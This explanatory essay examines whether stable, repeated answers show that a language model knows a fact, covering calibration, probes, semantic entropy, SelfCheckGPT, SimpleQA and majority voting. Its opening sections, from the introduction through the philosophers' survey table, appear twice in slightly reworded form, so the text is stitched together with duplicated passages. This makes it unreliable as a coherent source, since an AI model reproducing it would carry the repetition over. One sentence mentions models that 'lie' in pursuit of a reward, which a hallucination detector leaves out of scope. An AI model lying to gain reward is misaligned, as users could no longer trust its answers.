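# Do Consistent Answers Show That a Language Model Knows a Fact?

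## What a model's answers, confidence and internal states can show

A large language model is a program that continues text. After developers train it on a very large body of writing, it can answer many factual questions without looking anything up. If it is asked the same question fifty times, it may give the same answer every time or several different ones. The model's answer variability is how much its answers differ in meaning across these repeated attempts.

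Consistent answers are weaker evidence of knowledge from a language model than from a human witness, because a model can also repeat itself when it has seen one sentence thousands of times in training or when its training has favoured decisive answers. Researchers therefore disagree about what would show that a model knows a fact. Some accept repeated answers as evidence, some also require the answer to stay the same when the question is reworded, and others examine the numbers the model computes while producing the answer.

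### How a question becomes an answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", it passes the tokens through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The model predicts the next token from h, the last layer's hidden state at the final token. It multiplies h by a matrix W of learned parameters and adds a vector b, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. A token with score z gets probability exp(z) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives this calculation as softmax(Wh + b), the formula that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) gave in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* for the much smaller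 models of the time.

What comes out is a distribution over possible next tokens, and other software has to pick one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Berlin" gets a probability of 0.90, "Bonn" 0.06, "Hamburg" 0.02 and everything else 0.02 together. Sampling draws a token at random in these proportions, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Over 100 runs of the identical prompt, about 90 answers would begin with "Berlin". How far the same answer recurs in such a test is the model's agreement under resampling. (A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw.)

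Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of sampling one. It would return "Berlin" in all 100 runs even if "Berlin" had a probability of 0.35 and "Bonn" 0.34. The procedure produces this repetition whatever the state of the model, so experimenters who use it have to vary something else, such as the prompt. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), which tests whether small models recognise paraphrased names of household objects, takes one greedy answer per prompt and puts each name into five differently worded templates.

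### Confidence, calibration and AUROC

In the toy case, 0.90 looks like the model's confidence in Berlin. This reading doesn't work for longer answers, because "Berlin", "It's Berlin" and "The capital of Germany is Berlin" are three strings with three probabilities but the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead sample 50 answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and take the largest group's share as the confidence. For factual questions, a second language model does the grouping. If 45 of the 50 answers mean Berlin, confidence is 90%. Other researchers use the token probabilities directly or ask the model to state a percentage. These measures can disagree, so a finding about "confidence" is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers used.

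A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 such evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. Nearly all the base models, which have had only the initial training in predicting text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, including the small ones. The researchers propose that this is because correcting poor calibration lowers prediction error. If a model gives its top answers a probability of 70% but they are right 60% of the time, it could lower its error by shifting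 some probability away from them, and long training on text should produce such an easy improvement. The researchers proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that real training reaches this point, and their experiments support that assumption.

Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, often rewards good answers instead, and many of the post-trained models were overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also found commercially available models overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 frontier models to state their confidence and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Stated percentages are only one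 measure of confidence, though, and a model could state its confidence poorly while its sampled answers still tracked its accuracy.

A calibrated score can also be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right on 70% of questions and attaches 70% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out its mistakes. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports AUROC alongside calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one; 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The model in this example scores 0.5. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), which worked with open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, describes the reverse failure, in which confidence scores separate right from wrong answers well but are very inaccurate as percentages. AUROC is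 often more useful for judging whether a model knows a fact, because it measures whether a signal such as stability separates right answers from wrong ones.

### A memorised sentence and an internal representation

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin, with 90% confidence. We can't tell from the answer or the confidence how the model got there. It may have seen the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" so often that it can reproduce it word for word, in which case it might fail when a question is worded differently from that sentence. Or it may have an internal representation that links Germany, the relation "capital of" and Berlin, and that it can use to answer many different questions.

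Researchers have a rough picture of how such a link works. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) relays an account of how a model processes the sentence "The capital of Ireland is Dublin". In this account, some layers first add information about the country to the hidden state at "Ireland". The relation "capital of" then travels to the last token, and components in later layers extract "Dublin" from the relation and the enriched hidden state.

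Researchers look for a fact at some point along this path by training a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the linear form as g(Wh + b), which is also the form of the model's own output step. A probe is in effect a second output added to the model, with W and b fitted by the researcher to examples labelled with the right answers. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a linear probe's reading of the hidden state with the model's ordinary yes or no from the same run. A hidden state could thus carry "Berlin" in a form that a probe can read while the model answers "Hamburg".

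A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. A failed probe proves little, since it may be too weak to detect the information.

To show that a model uses an internal state to produce an answer, researchers need to change that state and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a question about the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The researchers found internal features for "Dallas is in Texas" and, separately, for "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the output changed from Austin to Sacramento, which would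 be unlikely if the model had only memorised the question with its answer. Asking the question repeatedly could not have shown this, because a model that had memorised the answer could also say "Austin" consistently. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce artefacts.

### Competing definitions of "knows"

Most later work starts from Petroni and colleagues' definition, under which a model knows the fact (Dante, born in, Florence) if it correctly fills the blank in "Dante was born in ___". They wrote one template for each relation and acknowledged that a better one might have drawn out more facts, so they treated their scores as a lower bound on what the models knew. On this view, a model knows a fact if at least one wording gets the correct answer from it.

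In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) consider a model that completes "The capital of Germany is ___" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called ___" with Hamburg. Some researchers say a model must get the paraphrases right to know the capital. Some also require it to get related facts right, so a model that says Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami should also say he lives in Miami. Others are more lenient. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions* counts a name as a persistent failure only when all five wordings fail, and *Hallucination-R1* (2026) suggests that a model that answers correctly but fails when the question is paraphrased may have the fact but be unable to give it consistently.

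The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes the traditional view that knowledge requires belief, truth and justification. Justification is required in order to exclude luck. For example, someone who is sure that a coin will land tails, and is right, did not know that it would. Few contemporary epistemologists think the three conditions are sufficient, since even a justified belief can be true by accident. There may also be a lightweight sense of "know" that requires only true belief. A teacher who wonders how many students know the capital of Austria can simply count those who answer "Vienna". Most scores on factual tests for language models measure knowledge in this lightweight sense.

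Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions a language model would have to meet. They then asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, to rate their agreement with informal versions of the accounts from 1 to 5. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2.

| Account of knowledge | What a model would need | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
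|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | High confidence in the true statement and in all that follows from it, and no belief that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | High confidence in the true statement, and a rationale that people can at least partly interpret | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as a basic state | The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
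| Intellectual virtue | High confidence in the true statement, caused only by an aim at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Successful prediction | Probably true belief in the statement and in its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Both groups liked the justification and virtue accounts best. These accounts concern where a belief comes from, which a count of repeated answers does not measure. I would not rely heavily on the percentages, though.

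## What a model's answers, confidence and internal states can show

A large language model is a program that continues text. After developers train it on a very large body of writing, it can answer many factual questions without looking anything up. If someone asks it the same question fifty times, it may give the same answer every time or several different ones. Answer variability is how much a model's answers to a repeated question differ in meaning.

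Consistent answers are weaker evidence of knowledge in a language model than in a human witness, because a model can also repeat itself when its training data contained the same sentence thousands of times, or when its training favoured decisive answers. Researchers therefore disagree about what would show that a model knows a fact. Some look for the same answer each time the question is asked. Some also require the answer to stay the same when the question is reworded, and others examine the numbers that the model computes while producing the answer.

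### How a question becomes an answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", it passes the tokens through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. To predict the next token, the model takes the last layer's hidden state at the final token, h, multiplies it by a matrix W of learned parameters and adds a vector b. This gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. A token with score z receives exp(z) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) writes this step as softmax(Wh + b). Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues gave the same formula in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) for the much smaller models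 of the time.

What comes out is a distribution over possible next tokens, and other software has to pick one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Berlin" gets a probability of 0.90, "Bonn" 0.06, "Hamburg" 0.02 and everything else 0.02 together. Sampling draws a token at random in these proportions, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Over 100 runs of the identical prompt, about 90 answers would begin with "Berlin". How far the same answer recurs in such a test is the model's agreement under resampling. (A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw.)

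Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. It would return "Berlin" in all 100 runs, even if "Berlin" had a probability of 0.35 and "Bonn" 0.34. The procedure produces this repetition whatever the model's state, so experimenters who use it have to vary something else. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tests whether small models recognise paraphrased names of household objects. It takes one greedy answer per prompt, puts each name into five differently worded templates, and concludes that the knowledge is missing only if all five fail.

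### Confidence, calibration and AUROC

In the toy case, 0.90 looks like the model's confidence in Berlin. Confidence is harder to read from probabilities when answers are longer, because "Berlin", "It's Berlin" and "The capital of Germany is Berlin" mean the same thing but are different strings, each with its own probability. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample 50 answers to a question, group those that mean the same, and take the largest group's share as the confidence. For factual questions, they use a second language model to do the grouping. If 45 of the 50 answers amount to Berlin, confidence is 90%. Other researchers use the token probabilities directly, or ask the model to state a percentage. These measures can disagree, so a finding about "confidence" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

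A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. Nearly all the base models, which have had only the initial training in predicting text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, even the small ones. The researchers propose that long training on text should remove miscalibration that is easy to correct. For example, if a model gives its top answers 70% probability but only 60% of them are right, it could lower its prediction error by shifting some probability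 to other answers. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its error. They assume that real training reaches this point, and their experiments support that assumption.

Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, often rewards good answers instead, and many of the post-trained models were overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also found commercially available models overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 frontier models to state their confidence and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. However, a model could be poor at stating its confidence while the agreement among its sampled answers still tracked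 its accuracy.

A calibrated score can also be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out its mistakes. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports AUROC alongside calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model in this example scores 0.5. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes the reverse problem in open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, where confidence scores separate right from wrong answers well but are badly off as percentages. AUROC is often more useful for judging whether a model knows a fact, because it measures how well a signal such as stability separates right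 answers from wrong ones.

### A memorised sentence and an internal representation

If a model answers with 90% confidence that Berlin is the capital of Germany, neither the answer nor the confidence shows how the model arrived at it. The sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" may have appeared so often in its training data that the model can reproduce it word for word. In that case, the model might not give the right answer when the question departs from that sentence. Or the model may have an internal representation that links Germany, the relation "capital of" and Berlin, which it can use to answer many different questions.

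Researchers have a rough picture of how a model links Ireland to Dublin in the sentence "The capital of Ireland is Dublin". *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) relays an account in which some layers first add information about the country to the hidden state at "Ireland". The relation "capital of" then travels to the last token, and finally components in later layers extract "Dublin".

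To look for a fact at some point along this path, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the linear form as g(Wh + b), which has the same form as the model's own output step, except that the researcher fits W and b to labelled examples. A probe is in effect a second output added to the model by someone who knows the right answers. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a linear probe's reading of the hidden state with the model's ordinary yes or no answer from the same run. A hidden state could thus carry "Berlin" in a form that a probe can read while the model answers "Hamburg".

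A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. A failed probe is little evidence that the information is absent, because the probe may be too weak to detect it.

Showing that a model uses an internal state to produce an answer requires changing that state and checking whether the answer changes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found separate internal features for "Dallas is in Texas" and "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento, which would be unlikely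 if it had simply memorised the question with its answer, Austin. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce artefacts. Still, the swap gives evidence of how the model reached its answer, which repeating the question could not have done.

### Competing definitions of "knows"

Much later work follows Petroni and colleagues' definition, under which a model knows the fact (Dante, born in, Florence) if it correctly fills the blank in "Dante was born in ___". They wrote one template for each relation and acknowledged that a better template might have drawn out more facts, so they treated their scores as a lower bound on what the models knew. Under this definition, a model knows a fact if it answers correctly with at least one wording.

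In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model knows the capital of Germany if it completes "The capital of Germany is ___" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called ___" with Hamburg. Some researchers say a model must get the paraphrases right to count as knowing a fact, and some say it must also get related facts right. For example, a model that says Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami should also say that he lives in Miami. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) is more lenient, and treats a right answer that becomes wrong under paraphrase as a sign that the model may possess the fact but cannot state it consistently.

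Philosophers have argued about the word "know" for much longer. On the traditional analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), knowledge is justified true belief. The justification condition is meant to exclude luck. Someone who is sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know it will, even if they turn out to be right. Few contemporary epistemologists think these conditions are enough, because even a justified belief can be true by accident. The word may also have a lightweight sense that requires only true belief. A teacher who wonders how many students know the capital of Austria can count those who answer "Vienna". A model's score on a fill-in-the-blank test measures knowledge in roughly this sense.

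Fierro and colleagues translated five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions on a language model. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, to rate informal versions of the accounts from 1 to 5. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2.

| Account of knowledge | What a model would need | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
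|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | High confidence in the true statement and in all that follows from it, and no belief that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | High confidence in the true statement, and a rationale that people can at least partly interpret | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as a basic state | The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
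| Intellectual virtue | High confidence in the true statement, arising only from an aim at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Successful prediction | Probably a true belief in the statement and in its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Justification and virtue, which did best across both groups, concern where a belief comes from, which a count of repeated answers does not measure. The percentages are limited evidence. About 38 computer scientists took part, so one person moves their column by nearly three points. The respondents also judged statements about a scientist who establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, not the conditions in the table's second column. When asked directly whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists.

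A small trial in the same paper shows how much depends on the definition of knowledge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under greedy decoding, answered that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. On the true-belief account, this contradiction means the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. On the justification account it does know this, because it could give a sound step-by-step reason. It also knows this on the predictive account, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right most of the time.

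Nearly all philosophers agree that nobody can know what is false. Even Hazlett, who denies that the verb "knows" implies truth, accepts that the state of knowledge requires it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*. A model's stored representation, however, can be false. A model trained only on West German newspapers from 1985 and asked for Germany's capital today may well answer "Bonn" in every sample and every wording, and represent Bonn as the answer in its hidden states. *KScope* (2025) calls such cases "consistent wrong knowledge", a contradiction in terms if knowledge requires truth.

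A model can answer a question correctly every time without having stored the fact. For example, a model that had learned only to name a country's largest city when asked for its capital would always answer "Berlin" for Germany, which is correct, but it would also always answer "Sydney" for Australia, which is wrong.

### Stability as evidence

A stable answer is evidence that a model knows a fact only to the extent that stable answers are more likely when the model knows the fact than when it doesn't. The strength of this evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of stable answers among facts the model knows divided by the rate among facts it doesn't know. Multiplying the prior odds that the model knows a fact by this ratio gives the odds after seeing a stable answer.

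The share of stable answers that reflect known facts can vary widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 facts, and answers stably on 95% of those and on 25% of the 40 it doesn't know. That gives 57 stable answers on known facts and 10 on unknown ones, so 85% of its stable answers reflect known facts. If the model instead knows only 30 of the facts and answers stably on 80% of the other 70, with the 95% rate unchanged, the counts become 28.5 and 56, and the share falls to 34%.

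Part of the fall comes from the harder questions. With 30 known facts, and the rate of stable answers on unknown facts still at 25%, the figure would have fallen only to 62%. The likelihood ratio measures how much a stable answer itself adds. It is 3.8 in the first case, where a stable answer raises the chance that the model knows the fact from 60% to 85%, and about 1.2 in the second, where the chance rises from 30% to 34%.

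Scattered answers lose much less of their value as evidence. In both cases, only about one in ten unstable answers belongs to a known fact. But that depends on the 95% figure, which will not hold everywhere. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models worked through grade-school maths problems step by step, the most common answer was almost always right even though it had only a weak plurality of the samples.

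How much a stable answer shows depends on how often the model gives stable answers about facts it doesn't know, and the experimenter's choices can change that rate. Under greedy decoding, every answer to a repeated prompt is stable, whether or not the model knows the fact. The ratio of the stability rates for known and unknown facts is then exactly 1. If the model knows 60 of the 100 facts, the chance that it knows any one of them stays at 60%, however often it repeats the answer.

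## The case for treating stable answers as knowledge

Suppose someone repeatedly asks a model where a minor nineteenth-century painter was born. If the model learned the fact in training, it should give one town most of the probability and name that town in most of its answers. If it didn't, it will still name a town, but many towns fit about equally well, so its answers should vary. Consistent answers would therefore be a sign that the model is recalling the fact rather than guessing.

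Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, illustrate this with two prompts. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model that has read about Messi many times may give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", the distribution may be flat, so a word drawn from it is likely to be wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* goes further, treating incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no "stable underlying semantic belief".

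The argument is very strong if guesses are spread across many answers. If 20 towns are equally likely, the chance that ten samples all name the same one is 20 × (1/20)^10, or about two in a trillion. But a model may strongly favour one town even when it is guessing. If that town has a probability of 80%, all ten samples name it about 11% of the time, and at 95% they do so about 60% of the time. Repetition is therefore good evidence of recall only if a model that lacks the fact rarely favours one answer this heavily.

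If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives in 95% of its samples are right about 95% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all base models are well calibrated, which is a reason to expect that their stable answers are usually right. The argument is weaker for post-trained models, many of which are overconfident.

### Semantic entropy step by step

To test the idea, researchers need to measure how much answers vary in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed semantic entropy for this purpose in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when every outcome is equally likely. Semantic entropy applies this measure to the meanings of answers.

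The method samples several answers to the same question and groups those that entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The comparison has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a claim. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model, DeBERTa-large, to judge entailment in both directions. When they checked it against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on the other.

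Next, the method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group to get a probability p(c) for each meaning c. The semantic entropy is −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over all meanings and measured in nats.

In the researchers' example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94 nats when these are treated as three different strings. It falls to 0.33 nats when the first two are counted as one answer with probability 0.9.

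Some developers don't release token probabilities. For such models, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, use a discrete version in which p(c) is simply the share of the samples in each group. With ten samples, three possible results are:

| How the ten answers divide by meaning | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
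|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 0.095 + 0.230 | 0.33 nats |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 | 1.28 nats |
| All 10 the same | 1 × ln 1 | 0 nats |

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so nine samples of "Rome" and one of "Paris" also give 0.33 nats. A score of zero from ten samples doesn't mean that the model always gives the same answer, because a model that gives one answer 90% of the time will still produce ten matching answers in about 35% of such tests.

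### How well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones

Kuhn and colleagues tested the measure on OPT, a family of open models, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. The model must answer TriviaQA questions from memory, while CoQA supplies a passage containing the information. The results below are for the largest model, with ten sampled answers per question.

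| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.6% | 82.3% |
| Average number of distinct meanings when right | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of distinct meanings when wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of the number of distinct meanings alone | 0.79 | 0.66 |

TriviaQA is the better test of stored knowledge, because a model can find the answers to CoQA questions in the passage it is given. On TriviaQA, the model's answers to questions it got wrong had about twice as many distinct meanings as its answers to questions it got right. But even the latter had nearly two meanings per question on average, so a rule requiring perfect agreement would have excluded many correct answers. Counting the meanings worked almost as well as computing the entropy.

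Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers best at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures made the samples more varied but less accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test on six post-trained models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school maths problems, and withheld any supporting passages. They sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1 to compute the entropy, and one at temperature 0.1 to check whether the model answered correctly.

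Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset. The averages for the other methods were 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping the answers, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer is true, and 0.687 for a classifier that uses the model's last hidden state. The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. All six models had gone through post-training, so the signal can evidently remain after it.

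A developer could raise a system's accuracy on the questions it answers by having it decline those with the highest semantic entropy. But an AUROC of 0.79 means that in about a fifth of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher entropy, so a single low score can't settle whether the model is right.

Some of these failures come from how the method groups answers. Llama 2 Chat 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although both are correct.

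### What the method leaves out

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only one kind of false answer, which they call confabulation. A confabulation is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets may sometimes correctly answer KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answer KRAS G12D.

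"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" excludes cases in which a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained errors, such as common misconceptions. It also excludes systematic failures of reasoning and cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. An error that the model repeats every time gets a semantic entropy of zero, the same score as a fact it recalls perfectly.

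The AUROC values count all wrong answers, including those the method can't detect, so the researchers regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a large share of all errors, because semantic entropy beat the hidden-state classifier, which could in principle learn to recognise other kinds of error. This second argument is weaker, because the classifier had only 400 training questions per dataset and a better one might have found errors that this one missed.

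### Checking longer passages

Manakul and colleagues applied the same idea to whole passages. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles about people and other subjects, labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand, and found some inaccuracy in about 73% of them. Their method, SelfCheckGPT, generates 20 more versions of each article at temperature 1 and compares every sentence of the original with each version.

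In one of SelfCheckGPT's five variants, a language model judges whether each of 20 new versions of an answer supports a given sentence in the original. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's score. A sentence that 15 of the 20 versions fail to support would score 0.75, which marks it as probably false. The researchers report that SelfCheckGPT detected false sentences considerably better than methods that use token probabilities.

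A true sentence can also get a high score if the other versions cover different parts of the person's life. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem with GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. They broke the biographies into 150 factual claims, turned each claim into questions, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. This separates variation in which facts the model mentions from variation in what it says about a given fact. The entropy of these answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true.

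### Asking the same question 100 times

OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark provides a more direct test with short answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

The researchers asked OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, each question 100 times at temperature 1. They took the most common answer to each question and compared its frequency with its accuracy. In every model, accuracy rose with frequency, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal. Frequency matched accuracy less closely for GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini than for their larger counterparts.

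SimpleQA is a hard test for the view that stable answers are knowledge. Its question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. This removed questions that those models reliably answer correctly, which are the cases that fit the view best. GPT-4o got only 38.2% of the remaining questions right, but how often it gave an answer still helped predict whether that answer was correct. The researchers also counted answers as the same only if their text matched, so they may have understated how often some models repeated an answer.

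### Questions with several right answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reached a more sceptical conclusion in an earlier study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They began with the hypothesis that a model's answers have low entropy when it knows the answer and high entropy when it is making something up. They sampled 200 answers per question at temperature 1 and estimated the entropy as the average of −log P(A|Q), where P(A|Q) is the probability of the full answer text A given the question Q.

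On TriviaQA, their model with 52 billion parameters did have lower average entropy on the questions it got right. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the AUROC of the entropy measure fell as the models grew. Larger models solved harder problems, but they often wrote many different correct programs, so high entropy no longer meant failure. The researchers concluded that entropy was not a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer, especially for larger models.

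Part of this problem comes from measuring entropy over exact text. Two programs that do the same thing count as different answers, just as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Grouping answers by meaning would help, but checking that two programs behave the same way is harder than comparing two short sentences.

Grouping doesn't help when a question has several different right answers. In one prompt, Kadavath and colleagues ask the model to name a celebrated civil rights leader, and a model that knows of a dozen could name a different one each time. The John Smith example has the same weakness, since a model that knew the occupation of every John Smith should still spread its probability over many jobs. Varied answers are a sign of ignorance only when the question has one right answer, which SimpleQA requires of its questions.

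The same study also offers evidence for using samples. Its models became better at judging whether a proposed answer was true after seeing several of their own answers to the question. The samples evidently contained information about correctness that the single answer did not.

### Majority voting on recalled facts

If a model's right samples agree while its wrong ones are spread over many different answers, the most common answer should be right more often than a single sample. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. With enough samples, the most common answer is almost always right. Researchers call this kind of majority voting self-consistency.

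The best-known successes of voting over repeated answers are in reasoning. The survey *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models (2024)* reports a gain of about 17.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For recalled facts, *Recitation-Augmented Language Models (2022)* had two models of 20 and 30 billion parameters write out relevant passages from memory before answering TriviaQA questions. Voting over more of these recitations, up to 20, tended to improve the answers.

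More recent results are less encouraging. Chiyan Loo tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and found that voting over up to 20 samples added only about 0.4%. Loo argues that voting suited earlier models, which made frequent and unpredictable errors. We should expect a small gain if the samples mostly agree already. The small gain also suggests that when a single sample was wrong, the model's most common answer was usually wrong too.

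Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They tested five open models, from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B, on two-choice questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training data ended. They drew 25 samples per question at each of two temperatures. Additional samples increased consensus but not accuracy, and no voting method consistently beat a single sample.

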